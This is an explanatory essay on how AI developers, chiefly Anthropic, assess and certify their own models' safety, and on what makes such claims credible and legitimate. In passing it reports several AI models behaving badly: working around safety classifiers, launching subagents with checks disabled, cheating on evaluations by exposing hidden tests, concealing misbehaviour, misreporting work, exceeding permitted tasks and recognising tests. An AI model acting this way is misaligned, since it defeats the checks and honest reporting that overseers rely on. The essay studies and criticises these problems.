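# Self-regulation and self-certification of AI safety evaluations: what makes them legitimate

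## What developers certify when they assess their own models

Under self-regulation of AI safety, the companies that build advanced AI systems write the safety rules, test their own systems against those rules and decide whether to release them. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little guidance. Some of their abilities are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that can explain virology to a student may also be able to help someone make a pathogen. The United States, where most leading developers are based, does not require a public authority to approve a new AI model before its release, as it does for a new medicine.

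A developer usually publishes a safety framework, a policy that links danger thresholds to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The tests, called safety evaluations, check whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. The developer reports the evaluations in a system card when it releases the model. For a leading model, the card can exceed 200 pages.

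### Assessment, certification and regulation

In self-assessment, the developer runs and interprets the safety evaluations of its own model. In self-certification, it also declares, based on that assessment, that the model meets a stated standard. Self-regulation is broader than either, because a company, or several together, also writes, applies and enforces the rules. Anthropic does all three for Claude, but a company that tests its product against a government's standard and declares that it passes is certifying itself without regulating itself.

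People who work on product standards classify assessments by who performs them. The maker carries out a first-party assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a hospital that tests a model before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither makes the product nor plans to use it, though it may still depend on the maker for access or money.

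### One safety claim, from scenario to publication

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company treats it as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Such a claim passes through nine steps: threat scenario, threshold, choice of test, elicitation, scoring, judgment, safeguards, release and publication.

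A threat scenario describes who might do what with the model's help. Anthropic set out its two scenarios three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are one model in two configurations, Fable for general use and Mythos with looser safeguards for vetted users. In the CB-1 scenario, someone with a basic technical background makes a known weapon. In the CB-2 scenario, people who lack rare expert talent make a new one. Anthropic takes that talent to be the limiting factor, an empirical assumption about biology and about the people who would misuse it. If money, materials or patience in the laboratory mattered more, a model that eased those shortages would be dangerous in a way the scenario doesn't cover.

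A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold when it can functionally replace the rare expert. *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi's review of the system card for an earlier model, compares this wording with the one Anthropic used before. The old description covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one covers only substituting for scarce, world-class expertise. thezvi judged the new threshold strictly harder to cross and complained that the system card presented as a clarification a change described in the policy as a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the policy. The new wording may well be better, since a named bottleneck is easier to test for than "significant" help, but Anthropic was changing a limit on its own releases.

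The evaluator must then choose the tests. Evaluators can't check whether a model helps people build a new pathogen by having them build one, so they use proxy tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both human-run and automated evaluations. The automated ones for the CB-2 scenario included modelling and designing RNA sequences, and predicting whether altered shells of AAV, a virus commonly used in gene therapy, would package their contents. These tasks are related to the feared ability, but specialists could disagree about how closely, and Anthropic made that judgment when it chose the tests.

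Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test even if it knows the answers, so developers keep a "helpful-only" version, with the safety training reduced or absent, and test that. Anthropic used such a version of Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found it more capable than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Weak elicitation produces a low score that makes a model look less dangerous than it is. An outsider who suspects this and wants to test the model more thoroughly must first ask the developer for the helpful-only version.

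Developers score a model's answers and then judge what the scores show, and their finding can differ considerably from what the scores alone suggest. On the same influence-campaign test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them) and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Both reasons are respectable, but Anthropic itself decided that they were sufficient.

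Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had also judged to fall short. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of evaluations and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion can be no firmer than the judgment about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". The corresponding passage on Opus 5.5 omits that hedge. Opus 5.5 may also have improved on other weaknesses, since Anthropic reports a lack of improvement only on "several".

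This kind of comparison has become a habit. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi described the same reasoning in that model's card, where Anthropic rated the model roughly level with Mythos and therefore below any threshold Mythos had not passed. thezvi accepted the inference, provided that a lower price and higher speed don't affect the danger, but objected that the autonomy tests had saturated and that Anthropic was going "on vibes". If a developer assesses each new model by its similarity to the last, a mistake about the first carries over to later models.

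Outsiders also have more reason to check Anthropic's negative finding on CB-2 than its decision to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The CB-1 decision commits Anthropic to safeguards without requiring it to prove that the danger is real, and if the decision is wrong, some biologists get needless refusals. An error about CB-2 would leave a more serious danger unrecognized.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Organizations whose research is hindered by these safeguards can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic therefore both chooses the safeguards and runs the program for exceptions.

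Two external evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, took part before release, according to Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on long and difficult tasks. According to METR (2026), it had ten business days of access through the interface that software developers use, under an unpaid agreement. It asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's own AI research, or had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its remit did not include chemical and biological weapons, and it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. Anthropic then reported that external testing had produced findings "consistent with" its determination on AI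 research, which is a weaker claim than saying that outsiders had checked the determination itself. Anthropic credited no outside tester in its summary of the chemical and biological finding.

Anthropic decided whether to release Mythos 5.1. In the model's card, it reported that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that input from external evaluators contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. Evaluators can contribute to a decision without having the power to block it, a difference journalists sometimes miss. Key4biz headlined its article *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni* ("Anthropic releases the first model approved by external parties"), but acknowledged in the text that the testing was neither a certification nor an independent authorization to release.

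Finally, the developer publishes its results and chooses most of what to show, though laws in California and the European Union now impose some duties. A system card also describes a model's behavior at one point in time, and that behavior can change later. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports repeated runs of a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless or borderline. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the prompts that a model ought to answer. On 5 November, it answered 56.7 percent and still refused about 99 percent of the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced the change to fewer blocks by the filtering system around the model. The change looks like an improvement, but the September system card could not have included it.

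For CB-2, Anthropic certifies that its own staff, using tests they chose, judge the model to be below a threshold that the company set for a scenario it also wrote. This is a much narrower claim than saying the model is safe. Help Net Security noted Anthropic's acknowledgment that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

### The case for self-assessment

It makes sense to let developers do much of this work because they know the most about their models. They know what went into a model's training and how its predecessors behaved, and they can watch it at work inside the company. By monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launched subordinate agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. An outside team with two weeks' access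 would be unlikely to have seen this behavior.

The developer also has the advantage of access to every intermediate version of the model, the helpful-only version and the internal workings, and can examine them without negotiating terms. It is also fast. The cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks apart, and a public agency that needed six months for a review would have finished after customers had moved on to a newer model. When a safeguard fails after release, the developer is the one that can tighten it the same day.

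Secrecy is perhaps the hardest of these considerations to answer. A complete account of a weapons evaluation would record which steps the model gets right, where it goes wrong and which methods draw out better answers, all of which would be useful to someone trying to build a weapon. Every additional reviewer also increases the risk of a leak. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to redact, but a company that merely wants to hide an embarrassing result can give the same reason.

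Developers sometimes report against their own interest. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic cited recent incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

These arguments carry weight, but mostly as reasons for the developer to run the tests. Knowledge and access are much weaker reasons for it to set the threshold, and weaker still for it to decide alone on release. Secrecy requires a small circle of trusted readers, but they need not all work for the same company. Only the argument from speed applies to every step, because any outside veto takes time and someone who believes that delay is itself dangerous will resist one throughout.

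### Credibility and legitimacy

A safety claim is credible if it is probably true, and legitimate if the way it was produced gives the people affected good reason to accept decisions based on it. Legitimacy therefore requires fair procedure as well as accurate results. For a claim about biological weapons, the people affected include anyone who could catch a disease, and most of them will never use Claude.

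Suppose an experienced virologist reads the Opus 5.5 card, spends a month with the model and agrees that it cannot replace a rare expert. The claim is now more credible but hardly more legitimate, because Anthropic still wrote, revised and applied the threshold and stood to earn money from the answer. The virologist's neighbors also had no chance to object. They could consistently say that the company is probably right and that it should not have made the decision alone.

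A fair procedure can also produce a false finding. A public panel with balanced membership, open hearings and published reasons might rely on a test that poorly elicits the model's capabilities, and so clear a dangerous model. One honest error would not destroy the panel's claim to acceptance, but making such mistakes every year would, because accuracy is part of legitimacy.

A safety threshold is partly a value judgment, so certifying a model takes more than getting the facts right, which an engineer might say is all that matters when inspecting a bridge. A developer that releases a model while holding its judgment about novel weapons "with some uncertainty" is deciding how much added risk of a catastrophe is worth accepting for faster research and cheaper software. No evaluation measures how much is worth accepting. The developer is making that choice on behalf of other people, and better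 tests, though welcome, will not settle who is entitled to make it.

Proposals for improving self-assessment date back to at least March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The report called for better disclosure and for the federal government to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems. It predates every model named above, and the administration that produced it left office in January 2025, but its main ideas persist among the four conditions that reformers most often propose. The first is independent review, in which a body that the developer does not control examines the developer's safety claims. The second is accreditation, in which an authority formally recognizes a reviewer as competent and independent, and can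 withdraw that recognition. The third is disclosure, which requires the developer to show enough of its methods and results for others to test its conclusions. The fourth is state supervision, which gives a public authority the power to review, correct or overrule what the private parties decide.

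## When a developer's own safety finding is evidence, and when it is not

When Anthropic reports that a model is below the CB-2 threshold, the value of the report depends on what Anthropic would have published if the result had been bad. The report is informative if the developer would have published the bad result, but not if it would have reported "safe" either way, even if the model is in fact safe. Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer would have done.

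### What a "safe" report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this exact:

*odds after the report = odds before it × (chance that an unsafe model gets this report ÷ chance that a safe model gets it)*

Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, and that a test catches 80 percent of unsafe models but wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. An honest developer will then report "safe" for 20 percent of unsafe models and 95 percent of safe ones. A "safe" report therefore multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by about 0.21 (20/95). This lowers the odds from 1:9 to about 1:43, and the risk from 10 percent to 2.3 percent.

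If the developer suppresses half of its bad results and reports "safe" instead, unsafe models get a "safe" report 60 percent of the time. A model reported "safe" then has a 6.4 percent risk of being unsafe. If the developer always reports "safe", the risk stays at 10 percent. The table shows the same calculation for 2,000 models, of which 200 are unsafe.

| What the developer does | Unsafe models it reports as safe | Safe models it reports as safe | Risk after a "safe" report |
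|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 40 of 200 | 1,710 of 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Suppresses half of its bad results | 120 of 200 | 1,755 of 1,800 | 6.4% |
| Always reports "safe" | 200 of 200 | 1,800 of 1,800 | 10% |

The test is equally good in every row, so a better test would not fix the problem in the last row. Doubt about whether developers report honestly also hurts those that do. A reader who thinks a company is equally likely to report honestly or to suppress half of its bad results should put the risk after a "safe" report at about 4.4 percent, nearly double the risk if the company were known to be honest.

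These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because developers can't measure how often a weapons evaluation catches a dangerous model without a set of models already known to be dangerous. The example also treats suppression as a false report that the model is safe. Staying silent would help the developer less if readers knew which tests it had run, because they could ask about the missing result.

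### Lies, choices and broken tests

A false "safe" report can come from dishonesty, from choices biased by the wish to pass, or from a flawed test run honestly. Dishonesty is the simplest case, in which the developer knows that its model failed but reports that it passed. This is risky for the developer because everyone who ran the test knows the truth and false statements can bring legal penalties.

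Motivated choices can bias an evaluation without anyone lying. An evaluator who hopes for a particular answer may pick a gentler test, stop looking for better prompts a week early, or accept a convenient explanation for a bad score, and sincerely believe that each decision is sound. These choices can distort the evidence as much as suppressing results. If they lower the share of unsafe models that the test catches from 80 to 40 percent, a truthful "safe" report leaves a 6.6 percent chance that the model is unsafe, slightly higher than if the developer hid half of its bad results.

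METR (2026) showed how much one such choice can affect a result when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on the programming tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

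METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. For the same runs, excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. The middle interval was so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

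There is a case for each way of scoring. Someone deciding whether to use the model for programming would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might well count cheating as success. A developer could truthfully publish 11.3 hours to stay below a danger threshold, or 270 hours to impress investors. METR published all the figures and considered none a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent judgment relied partly on the developer's own figures.

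Fixing the scoring rule before the test limits this freedom but cannot remove it, because a fixed rule can stop giving trustworthy answers, as METR found with its standard rule. Developers have similar freedom in how they elicit a model's abilities. Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic itself judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models.

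Some tests fail even when the people running them want the truth. The most troubling cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, evaluators learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. In the worked example, if every unsafe model recognized the test and behaved like a safe one, the test would flag only 5 percent of them. An honest "safe" report would then leave the risk at 10 percent, the same as if the developer always reported "safe". More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognize those too.

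Nobody seems to know how common evaluation awareness is. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but one limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR found Sol's visible misbehavior, which included cheating and concealing what it had done, somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which might have taught it to disguise its intentions. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since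 the model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI has a commercial incentive to remove visible faults, whether or not the model really improves. METR considers it impossible to tell the difference through ordinary testing before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Tests can also fail because they are set up incorrectly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked real outside targets during misconfigured evaluations. If evaluators are wrong about what a model can reach, they are also wrong about what their test is measuring. Anthropic then had to judge what caused the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who charges that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later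 backed away from that explanation. A faulty setup explains how a model could reach real systems, but explaining why it attacked them also requires knowing whether it thought they were part of the exercise.

### Whether developers keep their promises

Outsiders can't observe how a developer handles its bad results, but they can check whether it has kept its other commitments. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the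 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest at 13, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average for it as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

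Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so their scores don't show that the companies broke half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero for it. Other scores were too high. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

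The scores do show that the public could not check much of what the companies had promised, more than 15 months after most of them had signed. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and some were so vague that the researchers had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping them. Such a promise does very little to help outsiders judge a developer's honesty, because they would see much the same thing whether or not the company kept it.

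Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific, so it was easier to see when the company departed from it. The original version, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which drops that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

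Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining those safeguards loosely, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

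The critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable and object to how Anthropic had used it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, but credits it for admitting this openly and in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The text was always less binding than that, because Anthropic could revise it, and a later version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find that Anthropic gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

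Sam Bowman of Anthropic, whom thezvi also quotes, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still have some value because they make more of its conduct verifiable. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, the director of METR, welcomed the risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed limit, each step toward danger can look like a small and reasonable extension of the last.

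Anthropic's rewrite of its policy makes its promises about the future less reliable, since the company has shown that it will revise an important one when keeping it looks too burdensome. But Anthropic may now report its findings more honestly. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A company that can admit to a danger and carry on has less reason to deny it, though the admission may change nothing. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and came to see it more positively, but they also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

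One of the Roadmap's goals shows how far self-grading can be improved. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to building an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September. Anthropic had named the comparison in advance and chosen one it did not fully control, so it had less room to pick a favorable one at the end. However, the result depended on whose discoveries were "more substantial", and Anthropic still decided that itself.

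### Findings that cost the developer something

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI had been trying to make the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between such persistence and safety. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

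Bayes' rule explains why such a finding deserves more belief than a "safe" report. In the worked example, the honest developer flags 250 of the 2,000 models, and 160 of those (64 percent) are unsafe. The developer that suppresses half of its bad results flags only 125, of which 80 (also 64 percent) are unsafe. Suppression makes "unsafe" reports rarer but no less reliable, as long as the developer doesn't choose which results to suppress based on how dangerous the model really is. A reader can therefore take an "unsafe" report from a company of doubtful honesty almost at face value, as courts and historians tend to do when people admit something against their own interests.

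The admission is also limited evidence that the company is honest. It rules out a developer that always reports "safe", but one that suppresses half of its bad results still makes such admissions half as often as an honest developer does. If a reader thought the company equally likely to be honest or to suppress half of its bad results, a single admission raises the chance that it is honest from one-half to two-thirds. The risk after its next "safe" report then falls from 4.4 percent to about 3.7 percent, well above the 2.3 percent for a developer known to be honest.

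The argument also assumes that the admission was against the developer's interest, which is only partly true of Astra. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and customers would have noticed. OpenAI also had some interest in being seen as cautious, because it was under scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that METR reviewed from outside. None of this makes the decision insincere, but it makes OpenAI's handling of Astra weaker evidence of how it would treat a danger that customers would probably never discover, such as that a model they use to write software could also help someone design a pathogen.

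Outsiders can't check the finding either. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard, or whether an earlier model that OpenAI released would have passed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to this work, and that Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. According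 to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for safety, but it is not a finding that any model is dangerous, and outsiders know the original schedule only from the company.

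## Independent review: access, payment and the right to publish

In the worked example above, a "safe" report carries a 6.4 percent risk if the developer suppresses half of its bad results, compared with 2.3 percent if the developer is honest. An outside reviewer can bring the risk down to 2.3 percent only by seeing every result and being free to publish it. If the reviewer sees every result but may not publish any, outsiders read the same reports as before and the risk stays at 6.4 percent, unless the reviewer persuades the developer to be more candid. If the reviewer sees a random half of the results and may publish any that the developer suppressed, the risk falls to 4.4 percent.

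A reviewer's independence also depends on who selects it, who pays it and what other business it has with the developer. A developer that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, and a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor must wonder whether clients will stop hiring it after an unfavorable report. Refusing payment helps, but an unpaid reviewer still depends on the developer for future access.

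An auditor's other business with a client can matter more than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

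### How much an audit leaves to trust

Companies can describe very different kinds of review as independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. It defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

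| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test a particular system with limited access, as in the best reviews up to January 2026 | Much of what the company tells the auditors, and most of what lies outside that system |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | The statements and records that the auditors could not check |
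| AAL-3 | Leave fewer assumptions unchecked across the company's systems, procedures and risks | That the company is not carrying out a careful deception |
| AAL-4 | Check enough to rule out any deception large enough to matter | The auditors' own skill and honesty |

Anthropic claims, for example, that Opus 5.5 falls short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. An AAL-1 auditor could run biology tests on the model but would have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of how it had trained the model and what else it had built. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read training and governance records and interview staff. The auditor could rule out that the company was hiding a more capable model only at AAL-4.

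Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the two higher levels technically and organizationally infeasible for now. Anyone who relies on an AI audit today therefore has to assume that the company is not trying to deceive its auditors.

The levels grade the audit, not the company, so an AAL-2 audit could find serious failings. An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Such a change occurred when Opus 5.5 began answering many more biology prompts after its release.

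Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Its funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofits that developers invite to evaluate their models. They know the work first-hand and would also gain from rules that required more of it.

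### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place embedded evaluators at Anthropic. These are outside reviewers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees, a little like the examiners bank regulators station in large banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

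- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
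- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the access of the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Under the first demand, a developer may pay its evaluator as long as the sum doesn't depend on the findings. An evaluator on a fixed fee may still hope to have its contract renewed, but that worry falls under the fourth demand. The letter's signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, so the evaluators wrote these conditions partly for themselves. The signatories also described embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency and access for other researchers, not a replacement.

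### Anthropic's two evaluators

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly.

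Anthropic and Accenture already did a great deal of business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty's evaluators find that Claude is dangerous, they will damage a product that their colleagues earn fees from installing. This relationship plainly fails the Forum's condition on other significant business, even if every evaluator is scrupulous.

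Accenture does have the advantage of size. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and no nonprofit evaluator could quickly supply a large team for several developers at once. Anthropic also acknowledged the problem, saying that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. Readers can adjust for a conflict of interest that the company has disclosed, though it is hard to know by how much.

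Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to what the Forum asked for. On 15 October, Anthropic said that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may ask only for limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

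According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and doesn't accept compensation for evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. With that much money, METR can keep operating if it loses one developer's goodwill, but it would find it hard to study Anthropic's unreleased models if Anthropic withdrew its access.

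The usefulness of the right to publish will depend on how Anthropic interprets "limited redactions". On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had begun this work before the embedding agreement, and Anthropic treated the two as separate. METR's researchers interviewed staff and analyzed about 11 weeks of internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and believed that AI accounted for much of the increase.

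Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI R&D, which is what a reader would most want to know. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had removed a lot and made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR.

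McCandlish's second reason is serious and could fall under the Forum's exception for public safety. But it can justify removing almost anything that explains how a developer makes progress. If Anthropic's next redactions are limited to customer data, privileged information and architecture, the October agreement will have given METR much more freedom than it had in November's study.

Even with the redactions, the study allowed an evaluator to say publicly that Anthropic may have passed one of its own limits before the company had given its answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that AI had probably already crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

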